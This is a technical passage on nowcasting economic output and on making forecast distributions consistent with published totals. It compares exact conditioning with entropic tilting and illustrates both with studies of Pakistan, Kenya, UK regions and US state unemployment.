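*An econometric framework to nowcast low-frequency data* (Qureshi, Ramayandi and Ahmad, 2026) studies Pakistan, where the fiscal year runs from July to June and the final GDP figure appears about six months later. Its dynamic factor model treats annual growth as a weighted sum of 23 monthly growth rates, with weights that rise from 1 to 12 and fall back to 1. Dividing the sum by 12 gives ordinary percentage units. The full dataset has 31 monthly, 3 quarterly and 4 annual series, including trade, remittances, manufacturing and GDP.

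They nowcast each fiscal year from 2005–06 to 2022–23 once a month, using only series that would have been available at the time. The table gives the RMSFE in percentage points.

| Month of nowcast | Preferred model | Four other versions | Interpolating annual data first | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 2.29 | 2.32–2.55 | 2.54–2.55 | |
| December | 1.16 | 1.66–1.79 | 2.16–2.24 | |
| March | 0.96 | 1.63–1.77 | 2.14–2.22 | 1.58 (Asian Development Bank) |
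| April | 0.86 | 1.60–1.73 | 2.03–2.09 | 1.36 (IMF), 0.97 (provisional official estimate) |
| June | 0.83 | 1.56–1.78 | 1.90–1.95 | |

The fourth column is the best evidence for putting the annual total inside the model. Its model uses the same indicators as the preferred one, but first converts annual GDP into artificial quarterly figures by drawing a line or smooth curve through the annual values. It then treats these invented movements within the year as data, and its June errors are more than twice as large as the preferred model's.

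The comparison with the institutions is weaker. Qureshi and colleagues built the preferred model after comparing the other versions over the same 18 years, and none of those versions beat the Asian Development Bank in March or the IMF in April. The preferred model's advantage therefore depends on its choice of series, especially monetary ones. Without four of its monetary and price series, its June error rises from 0.83 to 1.38. The exercise also uses revised data, which the institutions did not have when they forecast. The gain over the provisional official estimate is not statistically significant.

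The error also rises after the year ends, from 1.06 in July to 1.16 in November, even though more data on the completed year have arrived. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that data from the new year may be irrelevant to the old one. But a correctly specified filter would give irrelevant data no weight, so the pattern points to a flaw in the model or to chance in a short sample.

The same model produces a monthly series of Pakistan's growth over the previous twelve months. The series matches official growth every June because the restriction forces it to, so the match doesn't show whether the estimates for the months in between are accurate. Testing those estimates requires a country with quarterly figures that can be withheld from the model.

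Akbal and Giannone run such a test on Saudi Arabia and Kenya, which moved from annual to quarterly reporting in 2010. They re-estimate their model as if both countries had kept publishing only annual figures, and report a strong correlation between estimated and actual quarterly growth. Their model covers 196 economies and uses no domestic monthly data. It estimates the quarterly path from growth in other countries, through global, regional, income-group and sectoral factors.

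Akbal and Giannone measure each quarter's growth from the same quarter a year earlier, so annual growth is roughly the average of the four quarterly rates. This assumes that the quarters of the previous year were equally large. If they were 80, 100, 100 and 120, and only the last quarter grew, by 10%, annual growth would be 3% but the average would be 2.5%. Akbal and Giannone also give a version with unequal weights.

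Two successful reconstructions do not guarantee good results elsewhere. Global and regional factors explain 59% of the variation in growth worldwide, but only 43% in Sub-Saharan Africa and 22% in the Middle East and North Africa. Where a country's growth depends mostly on domestic events, the annual total fixes the average for the year, but foreign data are little help in estimating when during the year growth occurred.

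The model's estimates of a year's growth in emerging and low-income economies change by an average of 3.2 points between October and the following April, compared with 1.2 points for the IMF's published projections. Akbal and Giannone attribute the larger revisions to the model's sensitivity to new data. They judge the two sets of estimates about equally accurate for countries with only annual GDP, which is impressive for a model without country experts. But if the larger revisions do not make the estimates more accurate, some of them are probably noise.

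### How a GDP release changes the recent past in Kenya

Kenya now publishes quarterly GDP, but more than three months after the quarter ends. *Nowcasting GDP Growth for Kenya* (Danov, Giannone and colleagues, 2026) estimates growth twice a month with a factor model that combines GDP with 11 monthly series, such as imports, electricity production and mobile payments. Year-on-year growth in quarterly GDP enters the model as the sum of three unobserved monthly contributions and is treated as missing until the statistics office publishes it.

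Each new figure changes the estimates by its surprise times a weight:

revision = Σ weight × (published figure − predicted figure).

This is the Kalman update extended to several series that arrive on different dates. In the random-walk example, the surprise was 6 and September's weight was 6/14. A figure that matches its prediction leaves the estimates unchanged, however high or low it is.

On 6 May 2025 Kenya's statistical office published GDP for the last quarter of 2024, and the model's estimate of growth in the first quarter of 2025 rose from 3.12% to 4.00%. That quarter was already over but had no official figure yet. Part of the reason for the rise is that the two quarters' growth rates overlap. Each rate measures growth on a year earlier, which is the sum of four quarterly changes, and the two rates share three of those changes. An unexpectedly strong fourth quarter therefore makes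 a strong first quarter more likely. *Tracking Kenya's economy in real time* (2026), a VoxDev article by the model's developers, describes the effect of GDP releases as "large but mechanical".

Such a revision can also make an estimate worse. In early July 2024 the office put first-quarter growth at 4.94%, well below the model's estimate of about 6.3%. Until then, the model's estimates for the second quarter had ranged from 4.83% to 5.78%. Afterwards they ranged from 3.47% to 3.89%, and the official figure was 4.6%. Other data also arrived during those months, but the estimates probably fell too far because the model treated too much of the first-quarter surprise as lasting. The model matches the published quarter exactly by construction, but the effect on the next quarter depends on how persistent the surprise is assumed to be.

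## Adjusting a whole forecast distribution to a published total

The Kalman filter attaches an error variance to every estimate. If the errors are normal, the estimate and its variance describe a whole probability distribution. A regional government preparing for a recession could use this distribution to find the probability that output has already fallen, which it couldn't get from the estimate alone.

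When an official total is published, the forecaster must decide how to adjust the spread of the forecast distribution as well as its centre. Exact conditioning keeps only the outcomes that add up to the total. Entropic tilting changes the distribution only as much as needed for its mean to add up to the total. The two methods can give identical point nowcasts but very different probabilities.

### Exact conditioning

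Suppose a country has two regions, the Coast and the Interior, and each produced half of last year's output. The nowcasts of their growth are 2% and 3%. The errors have standard deviations of 1 and 2 percentage points and a correlation of 0.5, so their covariance is 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1. The nowcasts imply national growth of 2.5%, but the official figure is 1.5%.

After the release, only pairs of regional growth rates that average 1.5% remain possible, so if the Coast grew by 1%, the Interior must have grown by 2%. If the original distribution is normal with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the conditional distribution is also normal. The least-squares rule gives its mean, μ + A(y − Cμ), and its covariance matrix, Γ = Σ − ACΣ, where A is the rule's matrix of weights, ΣC′(CΣC′)⁻¹.

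The Coast's covariance with national growth is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, the Interior's is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5, and the variance of national growth is 1.75. The discrepancy of −1 therefore lowers the Coast's mean by 1/1.75 = 0.57 points and the Interior's by 2.5/1.75 = 1.43 points. The variances fall from 1 and 4 to 0.43 each. They are equal because the regions have equal weights, so with national growth fixed, any increase in one region's growth must be offset by an equal decrease in the other's.

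Many models produce a distribution as thousands of simulated outcomes, called draws. If the draws come from a normal distribution, a forecaster can condition them on the official figure by applying the least-squares rule to each one. Suppose one draw has growth of 1% on the Coast and 5% in the Interior, an average of 3%. That average is 1.5 points above the official figure, so the rule subtracts 0.57 × 1.5 = 0.86 from the Coast and 1.43 × 1.5 = 2.14 from the Interior. The adjusted draw has growth of 0.14% on the Coast and 2.86% in the Interior, which averages 1.5%.

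Waggoner and Zha (1998), in *Conditional Forecasts in Dynamic Multivariate Models*, worked out exact conditioning for vector autoregressions. They write the restriction in terms of the future shocks ε as R′ε = r, where R describes how the shocks affect the restricted variables and r is the gap that the shocks have to explain. The shocks are independent with variance 1, so Σ is the identity matrix and the formulas above become

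mean: R(R′R)⁻¹r

covariance matrix: I − R(R′R)⁻¹R′.

Forecasters already knew how to calculate the mean, which is the set of shocks that satisfies the restriction with the smallest sum of squares. Infinitely many other paths also satisfy it, and Waggoner and Zha supplied the distribution of those paths.

Their second contribution concerns the model's coefficients, which are estimates. An easy shortcut is to draw coefficients from the distribution based on past data and then condition the forecasts on the total. Waggoner and Zha show that this gives the wrong distribution, because the total is also evidence about the coefficients. If growth turns out surprisingly low, coefficients that imply slow growth become more plausible. Their solution is a Gibbs sampler, a method that draws one group of unknowns at a time:

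1. Given trial coefficients, draw the unpublished values from their conditional distribution, so that they satisfy the total.
2. Add these values to the data and draw new coefficients.
3. Repeat both steps many times and discard the early rounds, which depend on the starting values.

Waggoner and Zha call a restriction to a single value a "hard" condition and a restriction to a range a "soft" one. A range suits a rounded figure. If published growth is 1.5%, the simplest method is to keep only the draws in which national growth is between 1.45% and 1.55%. In the two-region example, this would keep about 230 of every 10,000 draws.

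### Entropic tilting

A forecaster can reweight the draws instead of altering or discarding them. *Forecasting Using Relative Entropy* (Robertson, Tallman and Whiteman, 2002) introduced this approach, now called entropic tilting, to economic forecasting. It raises the weights of draws that fit the new information and lowers the rest until the weighted mean equals the required value.

Many sets of weights would give the right mean. Robertson and colleagues choose the set with the smallest relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If πᵢ is the original weight of draw i and πᵢ* the new one, relative entropy is

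K(π* : π) = Σ πᵢ* log(πᵢ*/πᵢ).

The relative entropy is zero if the weights do not change and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because exchanging π and π* gives a different number. For continuous distributions, an integral over the two densities replaces the sum. *Bayesian Benchmarking Small Area Estimation via Entropic Tilting* (2024) uses this form to adjust small-area estimates to a known aggregate.

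The weights that minimise relative entropy have the form

πᵢ* ∝ πᵢ exp(γxᵢ),

where xᵢ is the value of the total in draw i and γ is the number that gives the weighted mean its required value. A negative γ favours draws with low totals, and a positive γ favours draws with high ones.

With only three draws, the weights can be found by hand. Suppose the draws of national growth are 1%, 2% and 3%, each weighted one third, and the official figure is 1.5%. If q = exp(γ), the weighted mean equals 1.5% when 3q² + q − 1 = 0, which gives q ≈ 0.434.

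| Draw | Coast (%) | Interior (%) | Nation (%) | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.616 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.268 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.116 |
| Weighted mean before | 1.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | | |
| Weighted mean after | 1.42 | 1.58 | 1.50 | | |

The relative entropy of the new weights is 0.20. Dropping the third draw and splitting the weight equally between the other two would also give a mean of 1.5%, but with a relative entropy of 0.41. The new weights also update the regional means. The Interior's mean falls much more than the Coast's because the Interior is weak in the draw that gained weight.

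Tilting requires no new simulation, so a forecaster can try several totals in seconds. A forecaster who has stored the coefficients behind each draw can also use the weights to update the model's coefficients. Robertson and colleagues show that reweighting the forecasts amounts to changing the prior distribution of the coefficients, meaning the beliefs about them before seeing the data.

### The same means with different spreads

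For a normal distribution, the tilt can be worked out exactly. Multiplying a normal density with mean μ and variance σ² by exp(γx) gives

exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²) × exp(γx) ∝ exp(−(x − μ − γσ²)²/2σ²).

The result is another normal density with its mean shifted by γσ² and its variance unchanged. In the two-region example, national growth has a variance of 1.75 and its mean must fall by 1, so γ = −1/1.75 = −0.57. With several variables, tilting the mean of the total gives the same mean as exact conditioning, μ + A(y − Cμ), but leaves the covariance matrix Σ unchanged.

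| Distribution | Coast: mean (%) | Coast: variance | Chance Coast shrank | Interior: mean (%) | Interior: variance | Chance Interior shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the total | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.3% | 3.00 | 4.00 | 6.7% |
| Exact conditioning | 1.43 | 0.43 | 1.5% | 1.57 | 0.43 | 0.8% |
| Tilting the mean | 1.43 | 1.00 | 7.7% | 1.57 | 4.00 | 21.6% |

The two methods move the probabilities in opposite directions. The official figure was worse than expected, and tilting more than triples the probability that each region's output fell. Exact conditioning lowers that probability, because neither region is likely to have shrunk if national growth was 1.5%. The Interior, for example, could have shrunk only if the Coast had grown by more than 3%, which is unlikely given the Coast's nowcast.

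For a normal distribution with a tilted mean, relative entropy equals half of K, the statistic in Guerrero's compatibility test. Here K is 1²/1.75 = 0.57, so relative entropy is 0.29. Exact conditioning has infinite relative entropy because it rules out almost every outcome that was possible before.

Tilting can also include a target for the variance. If Ω is the required variance of the total, Robertson and colleagues' normal example gives a covariance matrix of

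Γ + AΩA′.

Setting Ω to zero gives exact conditioning, and setting it to the total's original variance, CΣC′, gives the same result as tilting only the mean. The two methods are therefore the ends of a range. A forecaster who tilts only the mean implicitly assumes that the total is as uncertain as it was before publication.

Whether that is reasonable depends on where the total came from. *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* (2020) argues that imposing a total from an outside source is often not a problem of inference, because the model did not generate that total. Tilting is then a decision to change the distribution as little as possible. This is a good argument for a growth target or another model's forecast, but an official total is data about the regions themselves. Tilting the mean in the two-region example leaves national growth with a standard deviation of 1.3 points after the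 office has published it, which discards much of the information the figure provides about the regions. If the parts add up to the total, exact conditioning is the better method.

### When a tilt goes too far

Reweighting works only if the original draws include enough outcomes near the new mean. If every draw of national growth is above 2%, no set of weights can give a mean of 1.5%. When the discrepancy is less extreme, suitable weights exist but may be concentrated on a few draws.

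One over the sum of the squared weights is a common measure of how many equally weighted draws the tilted sample is equivalent to. For a normal distribution, it is roughly the original number of draws times exp(−K). In the two-region example, 10,000 tilted draws are equivalent to about 5,600 equally weighted ones. If the discrepancy were two standard deviations, just large enough for the compatibility test to reject at the 5% level, they would be equivalent to only about 180.

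Robertson and colleagues monitor the largest weight and a related measure, relative numerical efficiency, which is 1 when the weights are equal and falls as they become less equal. They tilted a model's interest-rate forecasts to match those implied by futures markets. In September 1993 the model and the markets nearly agreed, and the lowest-weighted half of the draws still had about 40% of the total weight. A year later the markets expected much higher rates than the model did, and the lowest-weighted half had less than 10%.

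A severe tilt can make forecasts better or worse. When Robertson and colleagues imposed a standard rule for how central banks set interest rates, average efficiency was about 0.45 to 0.48, and the interest-rate errors three quarters ahead fell by 32%. Imposing a theory of consumption and asset returns reduced average efficiency to 0.05 at eight quarters ahead and roughly doubled the consumption errors. The diagnostics measure how strongly the model and the restriction conflict, and the forecaster has to judge which is wrong.

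Uneven weights can also distort the shape of the distribution. Suppose a forecaster tilts the three draws of 1%, 2% and 3% to keep the mean at 2% but raise the variance from 0.67 to 0.9. The weights become 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, so the distribution has two peaks, which probably doesn't reflect anyone's view of the economy. Montes-Galdón, Paredes and Wolf (2026), in *A robust approach to tilting*, avoid multiple peaks by choosing the new distribution from the skew-t family, which has one peak but can lean to one side and have heavy tails.

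Tallman and West (2022), in *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning*, relax the restriction by requiring only that the mean lie between a lower and an upper bound. If the bounds on national growth are 1.45% and 1.55%, the mean in the two-region example moves only as far as 1.55%, the nearer bound. Waggoner and Zha's soft condition would instead require every draw to lie between the bounds.

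Unlike shifting draws, reweighting never creates an impossible outcome. Subtracting 0.57 from a simulated number of bankruptcies would give a fraction of a bankruptcy, and subtracting it from a small share could make the share negative. *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* (2026) uses tilting for counts and proportions. It combines the distributions of the parts into a distribution for the total, then tilts that distribution so that its mean matches the mean from a model of the total itself.

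### Scoring a distribution

RMSFE evaluates only the mean of a distribution, so exact conditioning and tilting would often receive the same score. Comparing them requires a density score, which also accounts for the spread.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability density that the nowcast gave to the actual outcome, and higher is better. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the average distance between the draws and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two random draws. It is in the same units as the data, and lower is better. For a nowcast with no spread, the CRPS is the absolute error.

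The table gives the scores of the three distributions for the Interior's growth if that growth turned out to be 1% and if it turned out to be 4%.

| Distribution for the Interior | Log score, outcome 1% | Log score, outcome 4% | CRPS, outcome 1% | CRPS, outcome 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the total | −2.11 | −1.74 | 1.20 | 0.66 |
| Exact conditioning | −0.88 | −7.38 | 0.34 | 2.06 |
| Tilting the mean | −1.65 | −2.35 | 0.53 | 1.52 |

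Exact conditioning scores best if growth was 1%, because its narrow distribution was centred near that value. If growth was 4%, it scores worst, and its log score falls sharply because 4% is 3.7 standard deviations from the mean. An outcome that far from the mean should be extremely rare if Σ is correct and the regions add up to the published total. The CRPS penalises the same error much less, so forecasters usually report both scores.

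### Nowcasting growth in the UK's regions

Koop, McIntyre and Mitchell (2018), in *UK Regional Nowcasting using a Mixed Frequency Vector Autoregressive Model*, tested tilting on a problem much like the two-region example. At the time, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published UK output every quarter, about two months after the quarter ended, but regional output only once a year, more than eleven months after the year ended. A nowcast for 2017 could use UK data at the end of May 2017, while the official regional figures were not due until December 2018.

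The target is annual growth in each region's gross value added (GVA), which is GDP before taxes and subsidies on products. The figures are nominal, so they include inflation. Koop and colleagues assembled regional data from 1966 to 2016 and merged some regions to get nine with consistent boundaries. For example, London, the South East and the East of England form a single region. Where possible, they used the ONS's first published figures both to estimate the model and to score the nowcasts.

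Koop and colleagues use a vector autoregression with one observation a year. Each observation stacks 13 growth rates: four for the UK, one per quarter, and nine for the regions. A quarterly state-space model would instead have to treat three out of every four regional values as missing. But the model has 182 coefficients, including intercepts, and fewer than 40 years of data to estimate them when the evaluation begins in 2006. They therefore use a Bayesian prior that pulls most coefficients towards zero unless there is strong evidence in the data that they differ from zero.

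UK data change the regional nowcasts through the model's error covariances and through the adding-up restriction between regional and UK growth. Because of the covariances, unexpectedly strong UK growth in the first quarter raises the nowcasts for regions that usually move with the UK.

The second way requires a figure for the whole year, which does not exist until February of the next. Koop and colleagues fill the gap by assuming that growth continues at the latest published rate. If g₁ to g₄ are the UK's growth rates in the four quarters, each measured from the same quarter a year earlier, and w₁ to w₄ are the quarters' shares of last year's output, the annual figure is

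```
May:       g₁
August:    w₁g₁ + 3w₂g₂
November:  w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + 2w₃g₃
February:  w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + w₄g₄
```

Suppose the four rates turn out to be 3%, 2%, 2% and 1%, and the quarters are equally large. The nowcasts have to average 3% in May, 2.25% in August and November, and 2% in February. In May, three quarters of the annual figure is assumed. Exact conditioning would treat that assumption as fact and make the regional distributions far too narrow, so tilting is safer then. The case for tilting is much weaker in February, when the ONS has published all four quarters.

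### Results for the nine regions

Koop and colleagues compare their nowcasts with those of an autoregression, which predicts each region's growth only from its own past growth. The table shows results from the April 2018 working paper. The figures in the journal version, *UK regional nowcasting using a mixed frequency vector autoregressive model* (2020), may differ. For RMSFE and CRPS, a value below 1 means the model's errors were smaller than the autoregression's. For the log score, the table shows the gain over the autoregression, summed over the nine regions.

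| | Before any release | May | August | November | February |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average RMSFE | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| RMSFE, London and South East | 1.09 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| RMSFE, Scotland | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| RMSFE, Northern Ireland | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Average CRPS | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Log score gain | 0.79 | 5.32 | 5.53 | 5.58 | 6.54 |

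Without UK data for the current year, the model is barely better than the autoregression. Adding those data cuts its errors by about half, and nearly all of the improvement comes with the first release, in May.

Some of that improvement comes from older data. In January the model uses data only up to the year before last, because last year's regional figures are still missing. The May nowcast adds UK growth for all of last year and the first quarter of this year. Most of last year's UK figures were already available in January, so using them then would probably have made the May improvement smaller.

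Koop and colleagues do not show how much of the gain comes from the UK news rather than the adding-up restriction, since every nowcast after January uses both. A version with the UK figures but without the restriction would have separated the two. They examined the restrictions' contribution separately only in a later paper, *Using Stochastic Hierarchical Aggregation Constraints to Nowcast Regional Economic Aggregates* (2022).

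The autoregression is also easy to beat because it contains no information about the current state of the national economy. Over 1967–2016, growth in eight of the nine regions had correlations of 0.91 to 0.95 with UK growth. A forecast that gave every region the UK's latest growth rate might therefore also have beaten the autoregression by a wide margin. Comparing the model with that forecast would have been a better test of whether the model captures differences between regions.

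The evaluation covers only eleven years. The January forecasts were much too high in every region in 2009 and too low in every region in 2013, and both times the UK releases quickly moved the nowcasts in the right direction. Because RMSFE squares the errors, one recession can account for much of the average gain. The result is still useful, since regional governments most need timely figures in recessions, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary years.

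Koop and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a log score gain above 3 is strong evidence. The rule is less convincing when gains are summed over regions, because a recession that hits all nine regions is counted nine times.

The log score also shows a drawback of tilting only the mean. Between November and February the score rises from 5.58 to 6.54, although the point nowcasts do not improve. By February the ONS has published the previous year's regional figures, so the model forecasts one year ahead instead of two, which narrows its distributions. Tilting only the mean leaves the variances unchanged, so it could not have narrowed the distributions earlier. The rise suggests that the earlier distributions were too wide and that reducing the variances as UK data arrived would have improved the score.

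Results from a version of the model with changing volatility support this reading. Its point nowcasts are about as accurate, with an average relative RMSFE of 0.48 in February, but its log score gain is only 4.54. The two versions' forecast distributions have nearly the same centre, so the difference in log score gain must come mostly from their spread or shape.

The regional nowcasts matter less than they did in 2018, because the ONS has published quarterly figures for Wales and the English regions since September 2019. Koop, McIntyre and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciled Estimates and Nowcasts of Regional Output in the UK*, put the delay in publishing these figures at about six months, compared with about six weeks for UK GDP. A regional nowcast can therefore still be more than four months ahead of the official figure.

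### Northern Ireland and the North Sea

Northern Ireland has the weakest results. The May release reduces its relative RMSFE from 1.05 to 0.71, but later releases raise it to between 0.76 and 0.77. Its growth has a correlation of only 0.79 with UK growth, so UK news is a poorer guide to it. The adding-up restriction doesn't help much because Northern Ireland is so small that a large error in its growth barely changes the UK average. Once UK data are available, the nowcasts still have an RMSFE at least 20% lower than the autoregression's.

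The North Sea is even harder to nowcast. UK output includes oil and gas production on the continental shelf, which belongs to none of the nine regions. Annual North Sea growth has a standard deviation of 284 percentage points, compared with 5 to 6 for the regions, and a slightly negative correlation with UK growth. When Koop and colleagues added the North Sea as a tenth region, its RMSFE was 3.69 times the autoregression's before any release and 1.16 times in February. When the model allowed volatility to change, the May release reduced the North Sea's relative RMSFE from 1.82 to 0.53, but by February it had risen to 0.90. Adding the North Sea did not improve the other nine regions' nowcasts overall, so Koop and colleagues prefer the model without it.

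Leaving out the North Sea means the regions no longer add up to the UK. Suppose the North Sea produces 2% of UK output and its production halves, while every other region grows by 3%. UK growth is then 1.94%, and making the nine regions average 1.94% would put them about 1.1 points too low. Measurement error adds to the problem. Between 1997 and 2016, the gap between the regional and UK figures averaged 0.39% of UK output.

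Koop and colleagues chose tilting because the restriction holds only approximately. But tilting moves the means just as far as exact conditioning, so the point nowcasts in this example would be equally wrong under either method. The wider distributions under tilting only make the density scores worsen less. To move the means part of the way, a forecaster has to give the restriction an error variance, as Koop and colleagues did in their later models.

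## Totals that contain error or will be revised

An exact restriction assumes the published total is correct, but most official totals are estimates. Some are based on samples. The US unemployment total, for instance, comes from a survey of about 60,000 households, which may by chance include too many unemployed people. Early totals use incomplete data, so agencies revise them later. A total can also include activity that its parts leave out, such as North Sea output in the UK total.

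Differences in coverage often bias the total in a consistent direction. A forecaster can estimate the average gap from past data and subtract it before comparing the total with the nowcasts. The remaining error averages zero, and the restriction can allow for its variance.

### An error term in the restriction

A stochastic restriction adds an error u to the usual equation:

y = Cz + u,

where u has mean zero and variance R. The discrepancy now contains the nowcast errors e and the error in the total:

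y − Cẑ = Ce + u.

If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the variance of the discrepancy rises from CΣC′ to CΣC′ + R. The covariance between the nowcast errors and the discrepancy is still ΣC′, so the least-squares rule becomes

z* = ẑ + ΣC′(CΣC′ + R)⁻¹(y − Cẑ).

When R = 0, this is the exact rule, and as R grows, the nowcasts move less. In a state-space model, R is the error variance of the observation that represents the total.

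In the earlier random-walk example, the forecasts for July, August and September added up to 300 with an error variance of 14, and the office published 306. If the official figure has an error variance of R = 2, the adjustment adds only 14/16 = 87.5% of the discrepancy to the forecasts. The three months then add up to 305.25, and the remaining 0.75 is treated as error in the official figure. The compatibility statistic K falls from 36/14 = 2.57 to 36/16 = 2.25, because the same discrepancy is less unusual when the total also contains error.

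| Month | Estimate, R = 2 | Estimate, total imposed exactly | Error variance, R = 2 | Exact: variance the formula gives | Exact: true variance if R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 101.13 | 101.29 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| August | 101.88 | 102.14 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| September | 102.25 | 102.57 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

Making the estimates match this slightly uncertain total exactly reduces accuracy only a little, with true error variances 3% to 7% higher than the lowest achievable. But the formula that treats the total as exact badly misstates these variances, and August's true variance is more than twice the figure it gives.

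An office can have good reasons to impose a doubtful total exactly. Otherwise, readers would ask why the months add up to 305.25 when the same office has published 306. Consistency also matters if money depends on the figures, as when US federal programmes use local unemployment estimates to allocate billions of dollars. A sensible compromise is to publish estimates that match the total but calculate their standard errors with the true R. This works only if R is smaller than CΣC′, because above that point imposing the total exactly makes the nowcasts less accurate than leaving them unadjusted.

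### Errors related to the nowcasts

The formula assumes that the error in the total is unrelated to the nowcast errors. For a single total, let S stand for CΣC′ and q for the covariance between Ce and u. The share of the discrepancy to pass on is then

(S + q) / (S + 2q + R).

With q = 0, S = 14 and R = 2, the share is 87.5%, as before. But if the office fills the gaps in its early data with the best possible forecasts, later revisions come only from information that nobody had at the time, so neither the early total nor the nowcasts could have predicted them. Then q = −R = −2 and the share is 12/12 = 100%. The forecaster should move the nowcasts all the way to the early total, although their sum still has an error variance of 2.

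Economists call unpredictable revisions like these "news", and revisions that remove measurement errors "noise". Real revisions are usually a mixture. A forecaster with a long record can estimate the share of the discrepancy to pass on without estimating R and q separately. The share is the slope from regressing the final total minus the implied total on the first published total minus the implied total. A slope of 0.9 would mean passing on 90% of the discrepancy.

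### Choosing R

For a survey total, the published standard error is a starting point but covers only sampling error. Revision histories also capture late data and corrected sources. For example, the five final revisions to US payroll employment for March 2021 to March 2025 have a root mean square of about 528,000. If the sum of a forecaster's state nowcasts typically missed by 700,000 and the two errors were unrelated, the rule would adjust that sum by 0.49/(0.49 + 0.28), or 64%, of its discrepancy with the unrevised national figure.

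Five revisions are very few, and a revision history only measures the distance to a later estimate, which has errors of its own. Those errors don't matter when predicting what the office will eventually publish, but R should be larger if the goal is to estimate the true total.

The forecaster can also estimate R from past discrepancies, whose average square should be about CΣC′ + R. If the average is 16 and the model gives CΣC′ = 14, the estimate of R is 2. But with 40 quarters of independent discrepancies, the average square has a standard error of about 3.6, so the data would fit an R of zero or of 8 almost equally well. Any error in Σ also affects the estimate of R, because the average square measures only the sum of the two variances.

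R should fall as the total is revised, so a flash estimate needs a larger R than the full estimate that replaces it. When the revised total arrives, the forecaster should apply it to the original, unrestricted nowcasts. Nowcasts already forced to match the old total have an implied sum with zero variance, so the rule cannot adjust them to the new one.

### US state unemployment

The US unemployment total is harder to handle because its error is related to the nowcast errors by construction. The total comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), whose standard error is about 2% of the estimate for the nation but 8% in large states and 16% in small ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) therefore fits a state-space model to each state's survey estimates to separate the true number of unemployed from sampling error. The models also use the number of people receiving unemployment insurance.

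BLS used to adjust each state's model estimates at the end of the year so that their annual average matched the survey's. This was too late to correct the monthly figures while people were using them. The survey's annual averages were also unstable. A household stays in the survey for four months, leaves for eight and returns for four more, so sampling errors persist and averaging over twelve months removes less of them than one might expect.

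In *Small Area Estimation with State Space Models Subject to Benchmark Constraints* (2006), Pfeffermann and Tiller proposed tying the estimates to a survey total every month instead. Sampling errors are independent between states and partly cancel when added up, so the total for a group of states is much more reliable than the figure for any one of them. The difficulty is that the models have already used the same survey data.

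In a two-state example, the models predict 100,000 unemployed in each state, with an error variance of 4 (in thousands squared). The survey then gives 106,000 and 102,000, with a sampling variance of 12 in each state. The survey has a weight of 4/16 in each state, so the estimates are 101,500 and 100,500, each with an error variance of 3. They add up to 202,000, while the survey total is 208,000.

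If that total came from a separate survey with R = 24, the rule would pass on 6/30 = 20% of the discrepancy. But here a sampling error that raises the total also raises the model estimates, so q = −6 and the correct share is (6 − 6)/(6 − 12 + 24) = 0. If the models are right, their estimates already use all the information in the survey figures, and the sum of those figures adds none. Imposing the total exactly would raise each error variance from 3 to 7.5, whereas the ordinary formula would give a fall to 1.5.

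Benchmarking is still useful because the models may be wrong. They assume the states are unrelated, so each model counts three quarters of its state's surprise as sampling error. In a recession, all the states are likely to report more unemployment than expected, which sampling error explains poorly. If the states' true shocks were identical, the best weight on their average surprise would be 40% with two states and 94% with fifty. Imposing the survey total is a simple way to approximate that result without modelling how the states move together. Pfeffermann and Tiller expect that modelling those links would reduce the need for benchmarking but not remove it.

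### A filter for correlated errors

The ordinary Kalman filter assumes that observation errors are independent over time, but CPS errors are correlated. BLS therefore stored 15 months of sampling errors in the state vector, which gives the vector 30 entries for each state. A joint model for 12 states would need 360 entries, a heavy load for monthly production at the time. Pfeffermann and Tiller move the sampling errors into the observation equation, which halves the state vector. Their filter then tracks the covariance between each month's prediction error and the new sampling error.

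The calculation has two parts:

1. To get the estimates, the filter sets the variance of the total's error to zero, along with its covariances with the individual sampling errors. The estimates then add up exactly to the survey total.
2. To get the standard errors, it restores the true variances and covariances, so that they include the error in the total.

The filter combines last month's estimate with the new data but cannot reweight older observations. Without benchmarking, this limitation makes its standard errors at most 3% larger on average than those of the best possible method.

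Pfeffermann and Tiller tested the method on total unemployment in the nine census divisions, which are groups of states, from 1998 to 2003. This period was a good test because it included the recession that began in March 2001 and the attacks of that September. The separate model estimates added up to less than the national survey figure every month for about a year from March 2001. In some months the gap was more than twice the survey's standard error of about 135,000.

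Benchmarking corrected this as it happened, raising the divisions' estimates by an average of 2% to 4% in 2001 and by no more than 1% in the other years. It did not improve the estimates for New England, where the model estimates were already above the survey figures in 2001 and benchmarking raised them slightly more. Pfeffermann and Tiller conclude that the areas sharing a total should behave alike, but that the groups must stay large enough for the total to be reliable.

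They also report that benchmarking reduced the standard errors by 4% to 15%. These gains are hard to reconcile with their model, which assumes that the divisions are independent. They note that adding the total to this model provides no new information, so no benchmarked estimate could be more accurate than the best estimate from a division's own data. The filter without benchmarking is already within about 3% of that. The behaviour in 2001 is much better evidence for the method.

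### What BLS does now

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) introduced monthly benchmarking with the January 2005 estimates, according to *Improving estimation and benchmarking of State labor force statistics* by Brown (2005), who headed the programme. BLS first models the nine divisions using only the CPS and adjusts those estimates to the national total, then adjusts the state estimates to their division totals. BLS's *State Employment and Unemployment Technical Note*, dated January 2026, still describes this sequence.

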